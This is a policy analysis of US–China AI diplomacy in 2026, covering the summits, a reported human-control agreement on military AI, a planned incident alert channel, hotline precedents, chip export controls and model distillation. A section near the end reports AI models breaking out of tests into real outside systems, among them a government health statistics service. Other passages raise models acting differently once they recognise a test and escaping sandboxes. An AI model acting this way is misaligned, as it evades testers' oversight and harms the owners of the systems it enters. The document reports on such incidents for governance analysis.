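Apart from APEC's joint text, Trump and Xi issued only one, a declaration with Putin. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date. They also addressed UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) joked that their agreements would fit on an index card. Neither account lists anything about AI in the declaration.

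The claims about guardrails and human involvement in military decisions therefore come only from American officials. Xi's sentence on human control appears only in Beijing's account, but it is much easier to believe because he had said nearly the same thing in public in July.

### "Minimum guardrails"

After the meetings, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed SI and that both had a strong interest in it. He said they thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not gone into what the phrase meant. The fullest account, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says the leaders agreed to "establish" the guardrails, which goes further than Trump's remarks. Reuters reported only that the two men agreed that having guardrails was good, which is not a commitment to create them.

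The word "minimum" could mean almost anything. An American official might say that the voluntary testing of new models and the September accord with companies already meet it. A Chinese official could say the same of the existing security assessments for public chatbots. In either case, no developer would have to change anything. A stricter minimum, such as compulsory tests for frontier models in both countries, would conflict with what Trump had told APEC that same day.

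Trump's account is plausible. China has regulated AI services for years and Chinese officials are unlikely to call guardrails a bad idea, so Xi could have agreed without much discussion. The agreement therefore adds little information about Chinese policy. It adds slightly more about Trump's position. In May he had spoken only of possibly working with Xi on guardrails, while in November he said they both favoured having some, though he still could not say which ones.

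He also rated the Shenzhen summit 12 on a scale of zero to 10. He had given Busan the same score, and AI governance does not seem to have come up there.

### Bessent's account of a military agreement

Bessent's claim is more specific. He told CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of the interview, quotes three versions of the agreement:

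- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin "without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision an AI system makes. The second covers only major actions, but forbids AI to carry them out on its own. The third covers only how a major operation begins. A lawyer would treat these as three different rules, but Bessent was speaking on television and may have been paraphrasing. Without a text, nobody can tell which version, if any, the presidents agreed to.

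There are reasons to think something of the kind was said. Bessent described it the next day, raised it again when asked about competition with China, and insisted that the rivalry over AI would not affect it. Xi's recorded sentence on human control also suggests this. China had accepted a related commitment in 2024, when Xi and Biden affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

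The omission from the Chinese readout is weak evidence against Bessent's claim, since Beijing's main accounts of the May summit also left out an AI agreement that it later confirmed. A stronger reason for doubt is that American officials had probably misjudged or overstated Xi's agreement before, over the name "super intelligence" in September. Bessent may have heard Xi make a general remark about human control, or seen him nod to something Trump said, and reported it as an agreement about armed force. He also had a reason to look for achievements, because the trip had produced few tangible ones and officials had ruled out a tariff deal beforehand.

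Xi and Putin could have included the promise in their declaration. Its absence may reflect Russia's position more than China's, because Russia has resisted similar language in international bodies. But Trump and Xi could have included it in their own readouts, as Biden and Xi did in Lima, and did not.

The reported agreement is broader than the one made in Lima in 2024, because it would cover conventional forces and presumably cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer. Both governments published the same wording on nuclear weapons within hours of the Lima meeting, but after Shenzhen the public had only the Treasury secretary's recollection, in three versions, of what the two leaders had agreed.

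It would also require both leaders to give up more than the Lima promise did, which was little. In a conventional war, a side has a real advantage if its drones can keep attacking after the enemy jams their radio links, or if its software reacts faster. Both armed forces would be tempted to interpret the new promise loosely, and neither government has offered the other a way to check compliance.

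### What "a human being involved" could mean

If a commander wanted to send 200 armed drones against an enemy fleet, how much the agreement restricted the attack would depend on the stage at which a person had to be involved.

On the loosest reading, the commander only has to order the operation. Software could then choose the ships, decide when to fire and send the surviving drones back for a second attack the next day, without anyone reviewing these decisions. The agreement would forbid only an AI system that began the attack without orders. No government is known to want that, so the agreement would change very little on this reading. This is also the most natural reading of Bessent's third version, which concerns the launch of an operation.

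A second possibility is that the commander must also set limits, such as attacking only warships in a certain area until midnight. This would prevent the attack from spreading without a new human decision. But the drones would still pick their own targets within those limits, and if the software mistook a hospital ship for a destroyer, nobody would check the image before a drone fired.

"Involved" could also mean that an operator watches the attack, which goes ahead unless they call it off. This helps if the operator has time to understand what is happening and a working connection to the drones. In a battle the enemy will try to cut the connection, and an attack that takes eight seconds may be over before anyone has understood the first alert.

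The strictest reading requires a person to approve each strike. A drone would have to send its picture back and wait, and if the link failed it could not fire. That would rule out most of what armies hope to get from autonomous weapons. This reading would also need an exception for ships' missile defences, which sometimes have only seconds to react. Even with a person approving each strike, the checks might be cursory. Officers who approve 600 targets in a ten-hour shift have one minute for each, and they will probably stop checking carefully if the software has been right all morning.

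A requirement for human involvement is even harder to apply to cyber operations. An AI agent breaking into a network makes thousands of small choices, such as which password to try or which machine to enter next. A person cannot approve each one, so in practice human involvement would have to mean authorizing the operation and setting its limits.

Both countries' existing positions allow the looser readings. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves the appropriate level to be decided case by case. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described the weapons of greatest concern as ones with no human intervention during the entire process of carrying out a task. A single human decision at the start could take a weapon outside that description. Both governments could probably accept Bessent's third version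 without changing any of their weapons.

Bessent's word "major" leaves another gap. A war between the United States and China might well begin with something small, such as a drone firing on a patrol boat in the South China Sea. Nobody would call that a major military operation at the time, so two of Bessent's three versions would not apply to it. The agreement might miss the accident that leads to a large attack, though it would cover the attack itself, which everyone expects a president to decide on even without an agreement.

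Like the Lima sentence, all of these readings would still let AI systems advise the people who decide.

Both governments have avoided stricter written commitments. Neither endorsed the A Coruña declaration, and the United States voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Washington and Beijing may find it easier to accept such a principle from each other than from a conference, and also easier because it has not been written down.

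### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up most of the meeting. The two governments have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side or settle what happens to their trade truce, which runs out in January. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to extend the truce, but AsiaOne treats the question as still to be decided in Miami. Bessent said he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

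An AI agreement is unlikely to appear in the G20's own declaration. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reports that two members of national delegations said in July that American negotiators wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". AI was not on that list. One of the two complained that the Americans treated the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi". The United States has since asked the G20 not to govern AI.

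Any new result on AI is therefore more likely to come from the two presidents' meeting. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, both sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship. The ministry's readout gives no deadline and does not connect the plan to AI, but officials could use the plan to record what the presidents said about guardrails or military decisions.

The simplest step would be for both governments to publish the same sentence about human involvement in military decisions. This would require no new institution, and Trump could agree to it without accepting any regulation of American companies. If Beijing left the sentence out again, other governments would have good reason to treat Bessent's account as an American interpretation of a conversation.

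## The bilateral dialogue and the incident channel

Neither government said anything new in Shenzhen about how the dialogue and the incident channel would work. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the trade talks in New York in September and a speech Bessent gave on 10 November.

### Who leads the dialogue

The New York talks took place at JPMorgan's headquarters. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed that Bessent and He Lifeng, as each side's lead, had held a first dialogue on AI there. The spokesperson's Chinese wording could mean that the two lead the AI dialogue, or only that they lead the trade talks that included it. Neither government has since named anyone else to lead the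 AI dialogue.

The ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as translated in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That wording is consistent with the earlier session in Geneva in 2024, which diplomats ran. The ministry also said follow-up work would stay within the trade mechanism.

This arrangement uses the existing schedule of trade talks and puts the Chinese side of the AI talks under He Lifeng, who ranks far above the department head who led the Chinese team in Geneva. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers senior backing essential because Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can engage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could now stop the AI talks too.

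American officials have excluded several subjects from the talks. Greer said in New York that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not included. Bessent described the alert system as a way to communicate, not anything like a treaty. The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted. China has not publicly accepted these exclusions. Two days after Bessent's November speech, a China Daily editorial supported dialogue to prevent misuse but accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

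### What Bessent put on the agenda

Bessent spoke at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit group in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted by The Straits Times. He named three subjects: testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and alerting each other to serious incidents.

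He said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts, but only "expect" to exchange practices on testing and human judgement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the September agreement lists neither subject. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology, but Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) does not report any remarks by him on AI risks.

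An exchange on testing could be useful even if neither side promised to restrain its companies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested two technical problems that developers in both countries face, China Daily reported. One is how to test for loss of control when a model may behave differently once it recognizes a test. The other is how to build sandboxes, or closed computer environments for testing, that a capable model cannot escape. A better sandbox makes a laboratory safer without making its models more powerful, so a government gives up little by explaining how to build one.

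Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share because a good test of whether a model can, for example, break into a power company's network contains realistic examples of how to do it. Under Trump's June order, American agencies keep their hacking tests classified, so Bessent could probably offer only methods that companies or government institutes have already published. China may have less to offer at first, since it still lacks regular professional tests of models' guardrails. An uneven exchange could still benefit Washington if it made Chinese open-weight models safer, because Americans use those models too.

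"Human judgement in command" is vaguer. In a company, it could mean that an employee must approve an AI agent's changes to a live system. In an army, it leaves open what counts as human involvement, as did Bessent's later account of the Shenzhen summit. He did not say in the speech which of these he meant.

Some people want the dialogue to go beyond exchanging practices. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next", 2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri for the Chinese news site Caixin, proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. That would turn an exchange about testing into a discussion of rules, which Trump has so far resisted at home. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, would not go as far. He said at the same Brookings event as Chan and Sheehan that arms control was the wrong model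 for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms negotiators need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

### The round due in November

As of 6 December, neither government appears to have said that the exchange promised for November took place. No date, list of participants or result is public.

Officials seemed to expect progress at the Shenzhen summit. Bessent said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, and Phoenix TV reported that the Americans planned to make "super intelligence" a focus of their consultations with China during the APEC gathering. But on 17 November, the day before the gathering opened, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the AI round. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met, the photo caption on Abiri's article still described the next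 dialogue as set for November.

Officials may have talked about AI in Shenzhen and counted that as the promised exchange. The September texts use the word "exchange" and do not require a day-long meeting between delegations. But it would be odd for neither government to mention meeting a public deadline, and the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting omits the dialogue. The other explanation is that the round was delayed. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm, and officials could make up for it around the Miami summit. A longer delay would resemble the Biden-era talks, which never reached a second session.

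Sheehan had suggested a modest standard for judging the November round: whether it made the talks regular and whether it gave the two sides some way to communicate about fast-moving AI incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible, but neither has visibly happened.

### What a warning needs

A direct line between two capitals is technically simple, but the difficult part is deciding what should happen after a model does something dangerous in one country and before an official in the other acts on the news.

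| Step | What officials have to decide | Publicly settled by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | How each government learns of an incident inside a company | No |
| Threshold | Which incidents are serious enough to report | No |
| Offices | Who sends and receives warnings, at any hour | No |
| Message | What a warning contains and how soon it must arrive | Only that Bessent wants it to be prompt |
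| Reply | Whether the receiver must acknowledge, answer or act | No |
| Secrets | What the sender may leave out, and how the receiver may use the rest | No |

The governments may have settled more in private.

The company running a model will usually know about an incident before its government does, so the government usually can't alert the other side until the company reports it. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state agency, and less time if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too long for a warning about a model that is still active. Chinese rules require network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within hours, but they mainly cover attacks on an operator's own network, so a Chinese developer whose model had got into someone else's network might not think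 they applied.

The September texts dropped the national-security condition that Bessent had proposed in New York, and in November he described the threshold for a warning differently again. According to Newsroom America's paraphrase, he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. This version makes it clearer which country should send the warning, but it leaves a gap for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country modified a Chinese model and lost control of it, Beijing might say that it was no longer China's.

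The most detailed Chinese discussion is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. It cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would take up specific issues in November. The article suggests that they first agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They would then set rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if a government failed to report.

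That last demand goes further than anything Bessent has proposed in public. It also shows that someone close to the Chinese negotiators was thinking about runaway models as well as misuse. But the government can later drop ideas posted by an account of this kind, and Chinese officials have not repeated the proposal. The same post called for giving more countries a voice in the discussion, which Washington would resist.

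A threshold based on facts that a company can check quickly would work better than one based on damage, which nobody knows in the first few hours. For example, each government could promise to warn the other whenever a model has acted outside its developer's computers without permission and has reached a system in the other country. Some of these warnings would turn out to be trivial, but even a trivial one every few months would give officials some practice in using the channel.

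Bessent and He lead the talks, but they can't monitor an incident channel around the clock. Both countries have computer emergency teams that are used to handling technical alerts. Such a team could understand a warning within minutes, but it would have no authority to assure the other government that an intrusion was an accident. The White House or the Chinese leadership's staff could give that assurance, but they would need engineers to explain the incident. A workable channel therefore probably needs a technical office and a political one on each side, with a rule for when the technical office should alert the political one.

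Chan proposes handling secrecy through "selective sharing". The governments would begin with limited information, including incidents already known to the public, and leave detailed disclosure requirements for later. This would let officials try out the procedure on cases where neither side has much left to hide, but it would not prepare them well for the most important case, an incident that only one government knows about.

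A government that receives a warning might also use it against the sender. It could pass technical details to its own hackers, or publish the warning to embarrass the sender's companies. Governments that expected this would report late or not at all. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the experts interviewed saw room for agreed communication protocols between the two countries but considered mistrust a serious obstacle.

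### What earlier hotlines could do

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to John Kennedy took about half a day to reach the president in translation. The two governments set up the Washington–Moscow hotline the next year to shorten such delays. It carried text, not voice, because a written message gives translators time and leaves less room for misunderstanding. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knew that someone was at the other end.

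One use of the hotline was close to what an AI warning would have to do. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. American aircraft took off towards the area, and Soviet officers might have thought the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were there. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt.

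The 1963 agreement between Washington and Moscow created only the line and did not require either government to report anything. The two governments did not add a duty to report until 1971. They then agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres, staffed day and night, to exchange notifications in standard formats. The September agreement between Trump and Xi is comparable to the 1963 agreement, although the 1963 agreement also specified the equipment and the route of the cable.

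In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also compares the AI channel with these Cold War contacts. He argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a shared understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The nuclear comparison makes AI incidents look easier to manage than they are. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable and only governments owned the weapons, whereas an AI accident may look exactly like ordinary hacking and will probably begin inside a private company.

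Crisis lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record than those between Washington and Moscow in the Soviet era. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologize, and Jiang did not take the call for a week. When an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the US ambassador could not get a senior Chinese official on the phone for about twelve hours. The two defence ministries agreed to a telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, said in 2021 that on a few occasions a crisis line had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused.

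In these cases the equipment worked, but Chinese officials chose not to answer or had no authority to. An official in Beijing is unlikely to discuss a crisis with a foreigner before the leadership has decided what to say. Some Chinese strategists also think reliable crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China. A duty to reply within an hour would face the same problems, and Chinese negotiators would probably resist it.

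But a warning, unlike the conversation Austin wanted, doesn't always need a reply. A written warning that a model has broken into a particular hospital's computers, with instructions for recognizing it, is useful as soon as someone reads it. The most important rule may therefore be that a staffed office must confirm within minutes that it has received the text, without commenting on it. Regular test messages, as in 1963, would show whether the office was staffed.

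The 2015 agreement on cybercrime between Xi and Barack Obama is a closer precedent than the military lines. They agreed that their governments would promptly answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and set up a hotline to deal with problems. Ministers held several rounds of talks. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced them with a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once and then lapsed. Even with ministers in charge and a clear subject, the arrangement depended on both governments wanting to continue.

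### When a model breaks out of a test

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In several of Anthropic's cases, the company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

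Suppose the same thing had happened to a Chinese health service while the channel was in operation. The service's staff would see an intruder, possibly using American addresses, in a restricted part of a government system. They would probably suspect an American intelligence agency, since they would have no reason to think of a failed test. A prompt explanation from Washington would be valuable.

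Whether Washington would have to notify Beijing depends on which description of the channel applies. Under the American proposal made in New York, the incident would have to affect national security, and American officials could reasonably decide that a few pages of health statistics did not. Bessent's November version requires a "serious" incident, which doesn't resolve the question. Under Yuyuan Tantian's version, the case for notifying is much stronger because it expressly includes models that escape. The government holding the most embarrassing information would also decide whether the incident met the threshold.

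A minimum message would give the time of the intrusion, the system affected and a contact, and would state that a test had gone wrong and whether the model had stopped. American officials would probably leave out which unreleased model was involved and how capable it was. The hardest decision would be whether to describe the software flaw that the model had used. A description would help the Chinese victim repair its computers, but if American systems had the same flaw, it might also give Chinese intelligence a new way into them. Officials could wait for the software's maker to publish a fix, but the victim would remain exposed in the meantime.

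Chinese investigators could check part of this. They could tell from their own logs whether an intrusion had taken place at the stated time and what the intruder had opened, and they could look for the same traces elsewhere. They could not easily confirm that nobody had ordered the intrusion, because an AI agent sends much the same commands whether it is following an intelligence officer's instructions or has misunderstood a test. The developer's records would help, but a suspicious investigator would say that an American company could edit them, and the company would not want to hand over its logs. The investigators also could not confirm that every copy of the model had stopped.

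The timing of a warning would be better evidence than any assurance. A spy agency has no reason to announce a break-in that the victim has not noticed. A warning is therefore fairly believable if it arrives before the victim discovers the break-in, but looks like an excuse if it follows a Chinese complaint. An honest government thus has a reason to report early, but it can do so only if the company has noticed the problem and told the government.

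The real Australian case shows another limit. Australia's government most needed to know about the incident, but it has no part in a channel between Washington and Beijing. Warning China would have been useful mainly if the model was still active, or if Chinese systems had the same weakness. Most countries whose computers an American or Chinese model might enter are also outside the channel. In *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said the notification system could set a precedent for other countries. Until it does, they will depend on the developer, or on whichever government learns of an incident first, to tell them.

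## Chip controls, model copying and their effect on the talks

While officials were preparing the dialogue and the incident channel, the two governments were restricting each other's AI industries. The United States limits which chips Chinese companies can buy or rent, and accuses those companies of copying American models. China objects to the limits, defends the copying as ordinary practice and has drafted its own export controls. These disputes affect even today's narrow talks and would be central to any agreement that limited frontier models.

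### Chips for sale and chips for rent

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It bans sales of the best AI chips but allows some older ones under licence, the most advanced of which is Nvidia's H200. Since January 2026, officials have considered licence applications for these chips case by case if the seller meets extra security requirements. Before that, they presumed that applications would be refused.

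By 11 May, two days before Trump arrived in Beijing, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. The sellers had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. Both figures come from a congressional committee. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among the approved buyers. The Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

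Many of these chips may never have reached China. Nvidia describes its H200 shipments as limited, and in November it said they had stopped. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC there had been a "paucity of orders" because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips. The amount Washington approved for sale therefore doesn't measure how much computing power China gained.

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other listed places, mostly countries under American arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule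 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also now need a licence, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast a chip calculates, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it uses. An H200 scores about 15,800 by Nvidia's published specifications, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. The chips Washington approved for direct sale by May come to more than a thousand times the threshold. Officials could defend the difference by saying that direct sales involve older chips and known buyers, while a foreign data centre may rent out the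 newest chips. But the two policies together don't suggest that Washington has a settled view of how much American computing power China should have.

The November rule is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026)). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

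China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual phrase for American law applied to companies in other countries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The AI passages the two governments published in September contain no American promise about chips, so the ministry was probably relying on the general language about respect and fairness.

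### Copying models

A company with too few chips can use distillation to get more out of them. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this and similar projects. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and still requires advanced chips, but the developer pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

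In a White House memo in the weeks before the Beijing summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*). In July a senior White House official said that Moonshot AI had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Washington threatened sanctions. Within days China's commerce ministry replied that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models" (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

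The most detailed accusation came on 8 September from three American security agencies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since late 2024. To get around bans on Chinese users, the companies sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this.

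They also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, which is harder to establish. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. A large number of tokens shows that copying took place, but not how much of a model's ability came from it. The advisory also contains at least one mistake. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

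Chinese officials defended distillation at a meeting with Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that they called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The defence is partly right, since distillation is not illegal and the American agencies call it legitimate, but it does not address the complaint about disguised accounts and broken terms of use. The counter-accusation does not address that complaint either, because many Chinese models are open-weight and an American company can often study them without evading any restriction.

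The dispute could also hinder safety work. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous behaviour might also send it many unusual questions, and could receive altered answers without knowing. If Bessent's planned exchange on testing ever included tests of each other's models, the two governments would have to arrange access that the companies did not treat as an attack.

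### Beijing's draft list

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would go through a simpler licensing procedure, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the list is final, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

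The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Under the draft, officials could serve that aim by refusing to license a model that was too dangerous to release, which would also fit Bessent's wish to keep powerful models from criminals. But Beijing could also withhold licences in a trade dispute, as it has done with rare earths. Kimi K3 and earlier open models would stay available whatever Beijing decides, because the draft exempts public technology.

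The United States has eased its export controls on AI models, while China is preparing to restrict models and the methods behind them. In January 2025 the Biden administration added some model weights to its export control list as part of a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the scheme, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights, leaving US restrictions mainly on hardware.

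### Restrictions and summits on one calendar

The table sets the main restrictions and accusations beside the nearest talks.

| Restriction or accusation | Nearest talks | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: US tightens chip controls | 15 November 2023: Woodside | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 2 December 2024: US adds controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools | 16 November 2024: Lima | Statement on nuclear weapons, made before the new controls |
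| Spring 2026: White House memo on distillation | 13–15 May 2026: Beijing | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| 8 September 2026: agencies' advisory on distillation | 19–24 September 2026: New York and Washington | First exchange; agreement on an incident channel |
| 16 October 2026: China's draft controls | 19 November 2026: Shenzhen | General remarks on human control and guardrails |
| 16 November 2026: US rule on remote access, in force on 19 November | 19 November 2026: Shenzhen | The same |

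In this record, rivalry did not block safety talks altogether. In September the whole sequence took 16 days. After the advisory, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo (2026), *Scoop*). Two days later the press was reporting that China had threatened "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The delegations still met in New York that weekend, and the presidents approved the incident channel the following week. In November the remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

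The table is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The presidents had other reasons to meet, mainly trade, so the summits would probably have gone ahead whatever happened on AI. The results were also modest enough to be achievable despite a quarrel. Even if rivalry doesn't stop the meetings, it could limit what officials are willing to say in them. In Geneva, for example, the Chinese delegation turned quickly to export controls. An August editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, argued that mutual suspicion made restraint hard to verify because both powers regarded advanced AI as a weapon that favours the attacker.

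The dialogue round due in November may be an exception. Neither government has reported that it took place, and China was threatening countermeasures over the chip rule during the same weeks. Beijing could have delayed it in protest, but no official has said so, and a full summit calendar is an equally plausible reason for a delay.

Bessent claims that competition and cooperation on AI can proceed separately. He said in New York on 10 November that the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Ten days later he said the military understanding reached in Shenzhen had "nothing to do with competition". The agendas are separate in that American officials refuse to discuss chip controls in the AI dialogue.

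The policies behind those agendas are much less separate. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, therefore also runs a department that wrote the newest restriction on China's AI companies. In the interview about Shenzhen, he described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He treats keeping ahead as part of safety policy, and Chinese negotiators have little reason to see the two as unrelated.

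Diplomacy may also have held back the controls. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood "both sides of it", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump was speculating about Lutnick's motives, and the department says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. But Trump evidently thought it normal to weigh a chip restriction against the relationship with China.

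### Why a limit on frontier AI would involve chips

Export controls have little bearing on a hotline but a great deal on an agreement to limit what companies may build. Suppose Chinese companies were eight months behind, and the two governments agreed that nobody could train a model more capable than today's best American one. American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could continue for eight months, until the American lead was gone.

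Washington would want to keep chip controls in place during the limit because they would slow the Chinese companies down. Beijing would be promising never to overtake the United States while American controls made it harder to catch up. Chinese officials already suspect that American proposals for restraint are a trap, and this one would seem to confirm that. They would probably ask for looser controls in return for accepting the limit, but this would shrink the American lead and make stopping riskier for the United States.

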